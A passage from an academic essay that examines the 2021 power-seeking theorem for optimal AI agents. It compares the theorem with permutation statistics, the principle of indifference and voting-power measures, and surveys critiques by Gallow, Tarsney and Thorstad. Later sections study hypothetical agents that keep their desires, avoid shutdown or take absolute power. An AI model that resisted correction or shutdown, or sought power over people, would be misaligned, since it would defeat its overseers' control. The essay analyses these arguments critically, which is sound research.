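When the sequence of rewards is finite, a result for independent, identically distributed rewards doesn't guarantee a majority in every orbit, so the 2021 paper strengthened its result by using orbits instead. For example, a decision rule might go left if the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0 in any order, and right otherwise. Three independent draws from the same distribution produce these values with a probability of at most 2/9, so the rule is more likely to go right under every such distribution. But in the orbit of 10, 5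 and 0, it goes left for all six orderings.

This difference is small if only a few of many states matter. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, by Diaconis and Freedman, proves that if n exchangeable quantities can each take c values, the distribution of any k of them is within 2ck/n of a mixture of independent draws. With two possible rewards and three states out of 1,200, the bound is 1%. For all the states in an environment, it is greater than 1 and therefore useless.

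### The principle of indifference

Anyone who uses an exchangeable prior for a forecast has to justify it. The obvious justification is the principle of indifference, which Keynes named in 1921. It gives alternatives equal probability if we know of no reason to favour one. Turner and colleagues seem to rely on it when they write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to incentivise power-seeking under their conditions. They accept that designers' intentions count as prior information.

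The standard difficulty is that the answer depends on how we describe the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability of a side of at most half a foot is 1/2. These are also the cubes with a face of at most a quarter of a square foot and a volume of at most an eighth of a cubic foot, so the probability is 1/4 if all areas are equally likely and 1/8 if all volumes are.

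We can make the same change to Pac-Man's endings. Suppose the final screen records where he died, and he can choose between four places to meet the ghost. Left then leads to four endings and right to two. If all six rewards are different, left is optimal for twice as many reward functions as right in every orbit. Each count is correct for its own list of endings, so we can't use the counts to choose between the lists. Thorstad has raised a similar objection about shutdown.

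Norton explains in *Problems for Probability* that the physical properties of coins and dice determine which outcomes are equally likely. We don't know of any comparable mechanism that produces goals.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by requiring that equivalent versions of a problem receive the same probabilities. If we treat all permutations of the states as equivalent, this condition amounts to exchangeability. Jaynes hoped that a single prior would meet the condition in each problem, but infinitely many priors are exchangeable. An orbit majority holds under all of them, so we do not need to choose one.

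The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had also combined orbits with probabilities, in work on inductive logic from 1950. If each of three individuals either has or lacks a certain property, there are eight complete descriptions of the three. Carnap grouped together descriptions that differ only by a permutation of the individuals' names, which gives four groups, one for each possible number of individuals with the property. He gave each group the same probability and divided it equally among the descriptions in the group. He reasoned that a difference in names alone is not a significant difference between individuals.

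These groups are orbits. If the individuals are the ghost, the cherry and the apple, and the property is having a reward of 1 instead of 0, we can compare Carnap's prior with one that treats all eight descriptions as equally likely:

| Prior | Left better | Right better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all eight descriptions | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Carnap's | 1/12 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

The probabilities differ, but right is more likely than left under both priors. Right is at least as likely as left under any exchangeable prior if, in every orbit, at least as many members favor right as favor left.

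### Counting orders of voters

In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of voting power that counts permutations. If voters join a coalition one at a time, the pivotal voter is the one whose votes bring the total up to the quota needed to pass a proposal. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal.

For example, suppose Lee has two votes, Ann and Bob have one each, and the quota is three:

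| Order | Running total | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, Ann, Bob | 2, 3, 4 | Ann |
| Lee, Bob, Ann | 2, 3, 4 | Bob |
| Ann, Lee, Bob | 1, 3, 4 | Lee |
| Bob, Lee, Ann | 1, 3, 4 | Lee |
| Ann, Bob, Lee | 1, 2, 4 | Lee |
| Bob, Ann, Lee | 1, 2, 4 | Lee |

Lee is pivotal in four of the six orders, so his index is 2/3, although he has only half of the votes. Ann and Bob each have an index of 1/6.

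Like the Pac-Man count, this calculation uses all six permutations of three things, but Shapley and Shubik permute the voters and keep the voting rule fixed. The voters in their model have no goals, and the index measures how often a voter would be decisive, without predicting how anyone votes. The calculation also doesn't pair orders that favour one voter with orders that favour another.

The result also depends on what we count. The Banzhaf index uses coalitions instead of orders. For each member, we count the winning coalitions that would lose if that member left. There are three for Lee and one each for Ann and Bob, so Lee's share of the power is 3/5 instead of 2/3.

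### Counting preferences up to relabelling

Other models in voting theory do permute preferences. A preference profile lists how each voter ranks the candidates. The simplest model, impartial culture, makes all profiles equally likely. Theorists know this is unrealistic but find it useful for comparing voting rules. A variant called impartial anonymous culture treats profiles as the same if they differ only in which voter holds which ranking. Another variant also ignores the candidates' names. In both variants, the profiles treated as the same again form an orbit, and each orbit has the same probability.

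These models can estimate how often majority voting goes in a circle, with most voters preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For three voters and three candidates, the results are:

| Cases with equal probability | Cases with a cycle | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All profiles | 12 of 216 | 5.6% |
| Profiles up to the voters' names | 2 of 56 | 3.6% |
| Profiles up to the voters' and candidates' names | 1 of 10 | 10% |

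The chance of a cycle therefore varies almost threefold depending on how we divide the cases, which is the usual problem with the principle of indifference.

An argument about swapping candidates comes closer to the 2021 proof. Voting theorists call a rule neutral if renaming the candidates on every ballot renames the winner in the same way. Suppose one party has two candidates and another has one. Permuting the candidates' names on a set of ballots produces an orbit of profiles. Under a neutral rule, swapping two names on every ballot turns each profile that elects one of those candidates into a profile that elects the other. If the rule picks a single winner for every profile in the orbit, each candidate therefore wins equally often, and the party with two candidates wins twice as often as the party with one. With a single voter whose favourite wins, this is the Pac-Man example.

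### How much of the proof was standard

| | Permutation tests | Shapley–Shubik index | Models of preference profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies the goal, with the situation fixed | No, they permute data | No, it permutes voters | Yes, they vary the voters' preferences |
| Needs no distribution over goals | Yes, as they have no goals | Yes, as it has no goals | No, all profiles or all orbits are equally likely |
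| Pairs permuted goals | No, but they can pair labellings | No | Not in these counts, though neutral rules allow it |
| Concludes how agents choose | No | No | No, only how often a voting rule gives a result |

Statisticians had most of the general methods for the 2021 proof by 1952. They compared the members of an orbit, knew that a permutation never sends two of them to the same place, and could use a count within each orbit to prove a guarantee for every exchangeable distribution. They had also used swaps that reverse a comparison, in tests like the one on Darwin's maize. The 2021 paper cites no work on permutation tests or exchangeability.

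This machinery supplies all of the proof except the reason a swap reverses an agent's preference. In the maize test, the reversal follows directly from changing the signs, and in a neutral voting rule it holds by definition. Turner and colleagues derive it from the environment, using the copy of the smaller option set inside the larger one.

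## How philosophers have reused and criticised the argument

Gallow and Tarsney rebuilt the power-seeking argument using their own models of an agent with unknown goals. Each model has some symmetry between outcomes. Thorstad objected to counting permuted goals and to the conclusions about AI risk that people draw from it.

### Randomly sampled desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. Each way the world could turn out (a "world", for short) has a number D(W), which is higher the better that world satisfies her. She picks the act with the highest expected value of D. Her desires are "sampled randomly" if our beliefs about D have three properties:

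1. Every world has the same expected value, μ.
2. The value of each world is as likely to be at least x above μ as at least x below it.
3. Learning the values of some worlds gives no information about the others.

These conditions differ from exchangeability, under which all permuted versions of a goal are equally likely. They allow the values of some worlds to vary more than those of others, which an exchangeable prior does not. Conversely, if exactly one of three worlds is worth 1 and the others 0, and each world is equally likely to be the one worth 1, the prior is exchangeable but breaks conditions 2 and 3.

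For any one-off choice between two acts, Gallow proves that Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. His proof uses characteristic functions, a tool from probability theory, but pairing goals also gives the result. We replace each value D(W) with 2μ − D(W), so that a world valued 3 above the mean μ becomes one valued 3 below it. This reflection leaves the distribution unchanged and reverses Sia's ranking of the two acts. Like the swaps in the 2021 proof, it is an involution, meaning that applying it twice restores the original goal, but it changes the values themselves instead of moving them between worlds.

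In the version of Pac-Man's fork where going right leads to a coin flip between the fruits, going right is better in two of the three arrangements of the rewards 10, 0 and 0, and going left is better in two of the three arrangements of 10, 10 and 0. Reflecting the rewards around 5 swaps the 10s and 0s, which turns each arrangement of the first kind into one of the second. Gallow's symmetry therefore gives the two orbits equal weight, and their majorities cancel. Counting permutations alone doesn't settle how to weigh the orbits, because it only compares arrangements within an orbit.

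### Three biases

Even if each act in every pair is equally likely to be preferred to the other, a choice among more than two acts can be biased. Gallow shows this for desires that are "sampled normally", meaning that the values of all worlds are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Suppose one button delivers a prize for certain, and two others each deliver one of two further prizes, depending on a fair coin toss. Averaging two prizes makes an extreme value less likely, so the certain button is more often the best of the three and also more often the worst. It is best with a probability of about 37%, against 32% for each of the others. This is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring technology or resources leaves less to chance, and some reason to think the opposite. The bias is also limited, since in a one-off choice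 between three acts that lead to different worlds, Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing each act.

The next bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or let someone change them so that she will certainly choose a. Even if she cares about whether her desires change, she is comparing one world with the better of two others. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If the values of the three worlds come from the same distribution, the probability is 2/3, as at Pac-Man's fork.

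The last bias is towards choices that leave more choices later. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. A resolute chooser picks a complete plan and sticks to it, so she compares plans as if they were one-off acts. By the earlier result, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. But with ten prizes, nine of the ten plans begin by waiting. If her desires are sampled normally, each plan has a 1/10 probability of being best, so she waits on the first day with a probability of 90%. A sophisticated chooser, who predicts her later choices, compares the first prize with the best of the rest and is also likely to wait.

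This resembles the 2021 conclusion, but Gallow denies that it amounts to self-preservation. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with safety, so Gallow concludes that a resolute Sia with normally sampled desires will probably play. If the game lasts at most two rounds and each possible course of the game is a separate world, the probability is about 64%. If she cares only about whether she ends up alive or dead, it is 50%.

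Gallow prefers the more detailed worlds because a real agent might care about the act itself. Sia, for example, might rather keep calculating the digits of π than stop to repurpose humanity's atoms. He also warns that "more likely" need not mean "likely". A person asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. It is also unclear whether eliminating humans would give Sia more choices, since other agents tend to force her to make decisions.

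### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence, and he names the 2021 paper as the closest precedent for his positive results. He replaces the Markov decision process with a finite decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. The agent's utility depends only on that outcome, so there is no discount rate or sum of rewards over time.

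His "random agent" maximises expected utility and chooses at random between equally good options. Its utility function is drawn from an exchangeable prior that gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions and zero probability to all outcomes having the same utility. A claim about the random agent has to hold for every such prior.

In this model, a situation gives an agent power through the lotteries over outcomes that it makes available. Tarsney compares sets of lotteries in four ways:

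| How the larger set relates to the smaller | Tarsney's result for a random agent |
|---|---|
| Contains it, and more | More likely to choose the larger set |
| Contains it with room to spare in every direction | Chooses the larger set with probability 1 |
| Contains a relabelled copy of it, and more | At least as likely to choose the larger set |
| Contains a relabelled copy with room to spare in every direction | More likely to choose the larger set |

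Pac-Man might have to choose between getting only the cherry and getting a choice of the cherry or the apple. He takes the larger menu whenever he prefers the apple, and half the time when he prefers the cherry, since both menus then give him the same fruit. If he is equally likely to prefer either fruit and never values them equally, he takes the larger menu with probability 3/4. Tarsney treats survival as the larger menu, because an agent that survives could in principle do nothing and get whatever would have followed its death.

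"Room to spare" means that the agent can always move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. An agent with any preferences will then strictly prefer the larger set, and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney's example is an all-purpose resource such as money or energy, but he admits that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs that rule out such a clean comparison.

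The comparisons that use relabelling are closest to the 2021 theorem. Tarsney allows any permutation, whereas Turner and colleagues allow only involutions, and this difference matters. Take two lotteries over outcomes X, Y and Z. The first gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the second gives them 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Each is a relabelled copy of the other, but the relabelling moves all three outcomes round in a circle. If one outcome is worth 6 and the others nothing, the expected utilities are:

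| Outcome worth 6 | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 2 |

The agent prefers the second lottery under two of the three goals. A prior that divides nearly all its probability equally among goals very close to these three meets Tarsney's conditions, but it makes the agent about twice as likely to choose the second lottery as the first. His proof assumes that the agent is equally likely to choose either lottery, which is true when the permutation is an involution but not for every permutation. Both of his results about relabelled copies need to be restricted to involutions.

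### An extra option that wins no votes

Even with an involution, a relabelled copy and an extra option do not guarantee an advantage. Tarsney shows this with an agent that can go up to a single lottery or down to a choice between two:

| Lottery | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping X with Y turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, so the lower set contains a copy of the upper set plus one more option. But Z has the same probability in every lottery, so an agent goes up if it prefers X to Y and down if it prefers Y to X. The extra option is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway, so the goals in every orbit split evenly between up and down.

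This seems to conflict with the 2021 paper. Turner and colleagues' theorem about the long run has a clause that applies whenever the larger set has a non-dominated option (one that is strictly best for some goal) outside the copy. The clause rules out the reverse claim, that the smaller set does at least as well for most distributions. Suppose X, Y and Z are states where the agent stays for good. The theorem lets the two sets share states with each other, but not with any other non-dominated option. There are no other options here, so this condition holds. The second lower lottery is strictly best for any agent that prefers Y, so the clause applies. But the vote is even in every orbit, so the reverse claim is true.

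Tarsney's case therefore appears to be a counterexample to this clause as Turner and colleagues word it. When a single option is compared with its copy, one repair would be to require that the extra option is best for some goal that ranks the original above the copy. The corollary about shutdown already meets this requirement. If the ghost is worth 5, the cherry 0 and the apple 10, Pac-Man prefers the ghost to the cherry but still goes right to get the apple.

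The 2021 result for impatient agents passes the test, because rewards along the way break the tie. Add a corridor to the upper path so that both paths have the same number of steps, and let γ be 1/2. Suppose Y is worth 12, the corridor 3 and everything else nothing. Going up then scores 3.5, the first lower lottery 3 and the second 4. The corridor's reward makes going up better than the first lottery, which is its copy, but the second lottery, the extra option, is better than both. There are 30 ways to assign 12, 3 and four zeros to the six states (the start, the corridor, the junction and the three outcomes). Going down is better in 15 of them, going up is better in 13, and they tie in the other two.

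Tarsney restores a strict tendency in his own model by requiring the set of lotteries that contains the relabelled copy to extend beyond it in every direction. He acknowledges that this condition excludes more cases than necessary. It excludes Pac-Man's ghost, which is a certain outcome, because no set of lotteries can extend beyond a certain outcome in every direction. For the original fork, where right wins by two to one if all rewards differ, Tarsney's general results therefore guarantee only that right is at least as likely as left.

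### Situations that power cannot rank

Many pairs of situations satisfy none of the four comparisons, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could cover these pairs and still predict what random agents do. His proof compares two machines that give an agent different kinds of control over four outcomes. One lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The other lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and gives each of the rest 1/6.

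An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It gets 1 from the first machine and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 1/3 from the first machine and 1/2 from the second. The first machine is better for every goal in the orbit of the first goal, and the second machine is better for every goal in the orbit of the second, so the 2021 definition of "most" cannot rank the machines either. We can compare any two states by POWER once we choose a distribution, but for independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both machines have a POWER of 0.6.

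Tarsney concludes that convergence might have little predictive value in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. It has more predictive value in the case of absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, it can do no better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

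### Dreamland

Thorstad calls the 2021 framework the "Orbital Markov Model" and treats counting permuted rewards as the feature that unites this family of theorems. He contrasts it with Benson-Tilsen and Soares's earlier resource model, which does not use permutations.

His restatement of the mathematics has two slips. In both papers, his formula for "most" requires strictly more members of each orbit to favour the larger set, although he explains it in words as "at least as many". The original inequality is not strict, and a strict version would be false because a goal that rewards every state equally produces a 0 to 0 tie. He also uses the theorem for impatient agents to conclude that, at every discount rate, most goals favour entering a room over shutting down. That theorem doesn't apply, because the agent has to pass through the room's entrance first, whereas shutdown starts at once.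 The long-run corollary does support the comparison, and his objections don't depend on either slip.

The Dreamland objection, which Thorstad first made in 2024, replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can move freely between them but can never leave, and it does something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem now favours going there. Suppose Pac-Man's left turn leads to 98 dream states and his right turn to the two fruits. If all the rewards differ and he cares only about where he ends up, left is best for 98% of the goals in every orbit.

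Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems have two ways to respond. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then the danger has an easy technical fix. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are nearly alike and value them similarly. He has some sympathy with the second reply, but argues that defenders who make it give up the counting argument. If 98 dream states can count as one, then the fact that shutdown is a single state is not much evidence of how agents will treat it.

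The second reply still allows some counting. If a goal can distinguish only dreaming, the cherry and the apple, there are three rewards to permute, and right again wins by two to one. But someone has to decide beforehand what the goal can distinguish, and the theorem gives no way to decide this.

### How finely goals divide the world

Turner's example of goals that score an agent's entire history raises the same difficulty. A tendency to stay alive appeared there only when goals ignored actions, including those that have no effect after death. The difference between scoring actions and ignoring them grows with the length of the history. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between left and right, and going left first kills it. Goals that score actions still split evenly between the two first moves. Goals that score only observations favour going right first by 512 to 1, provided that a living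 agent sees something different after every sequence of moves and the scores all differ.

In Gallow's trees, by contrast, an agent can care about its acts and still be biased towards having more choices, because death ends its choices. The result depends on whether a dead agent still has actions that can be scored under a goal.

It would be odd to train a system whose goal depended on which buttons it would have pressed while switched off. That is a good reason to set such goals aside, but it is a claim about training, and the case for treating all dream states alike also rests on a claim about training. The 2021 theorem still holds for any given list of states, but these objections show that "most goals" has no fixed meaning until we choose the list.

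### From permuted goals to actual agents

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permuted ones. This objection would hold even if everyone agreed on the states. His shutdown-seeking agent lives in an environment with eight states. It values shutdown at 3 and the other seven states at 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Shutdown is strictly best in the long run under only 321 of the 1,680 possible arrangements of these values, or about 19%.

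Thorstad's 2024 paper distinguishes two readings of a claim about most permutations. On the internal reading, the claim describes how a particular agent reasons. This cannot be right, because the agent's expected reward already accounts for any uncertainty it has about its rewards, so it has no reason to consider further permutations. On the external reading, the claim is that the agent could easily have ended up with permuted values if its designers or training had been slightly different. If true, this would make the count relevant, but nothing in the theorem supports it.

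He illustrates the problem with an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Helping is best in only 6 of the 24 arrangements of these values, and adding more crimes to the list would lower that share. But this does not make him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing did not assign the values at random.

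This seems right, and Turner and colleagues had conceded much of it by noting that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. Tarsney also says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that desires are random, but thinks it is fair to ask whether an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task.

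A forecast therefore needs a premise about training, and the count shows how strongly training would have to favour shutdown to make it likely. In Thorstad's environment, if training made each of the 321 arrangements that favour shutdown five times as likely as each of the other 1,359, the agent would shut itself down with a probability of at least 54%. With 98 harmful endings and one shutdown state, training would have to favour shutdown by more than 98 to 1. To support the opposite forecast, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects at random among the goals that fit its data.

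Thorstad expects training to favour safe goals strongly, because a superintelligent agent would be good at learning morality. As evidence, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence about what an agent would do, because an answer to a hypothetical question mainly tests moral understanding, which his 2024 paper separates from moral motivation.

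### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad argues that even if a good premise about training implied that AI agents would tend to avoid shutdown, this would not establish an existential risk. The argument for such a risk requires agents to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture on this point, extrapolating from their results that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

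Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. He gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who will each accept whatever toppings any one of them suggests. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, in Tarsney's sense, without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. He leaves for later work the question of when an agent that wants power for itself also has reason to take it from others.
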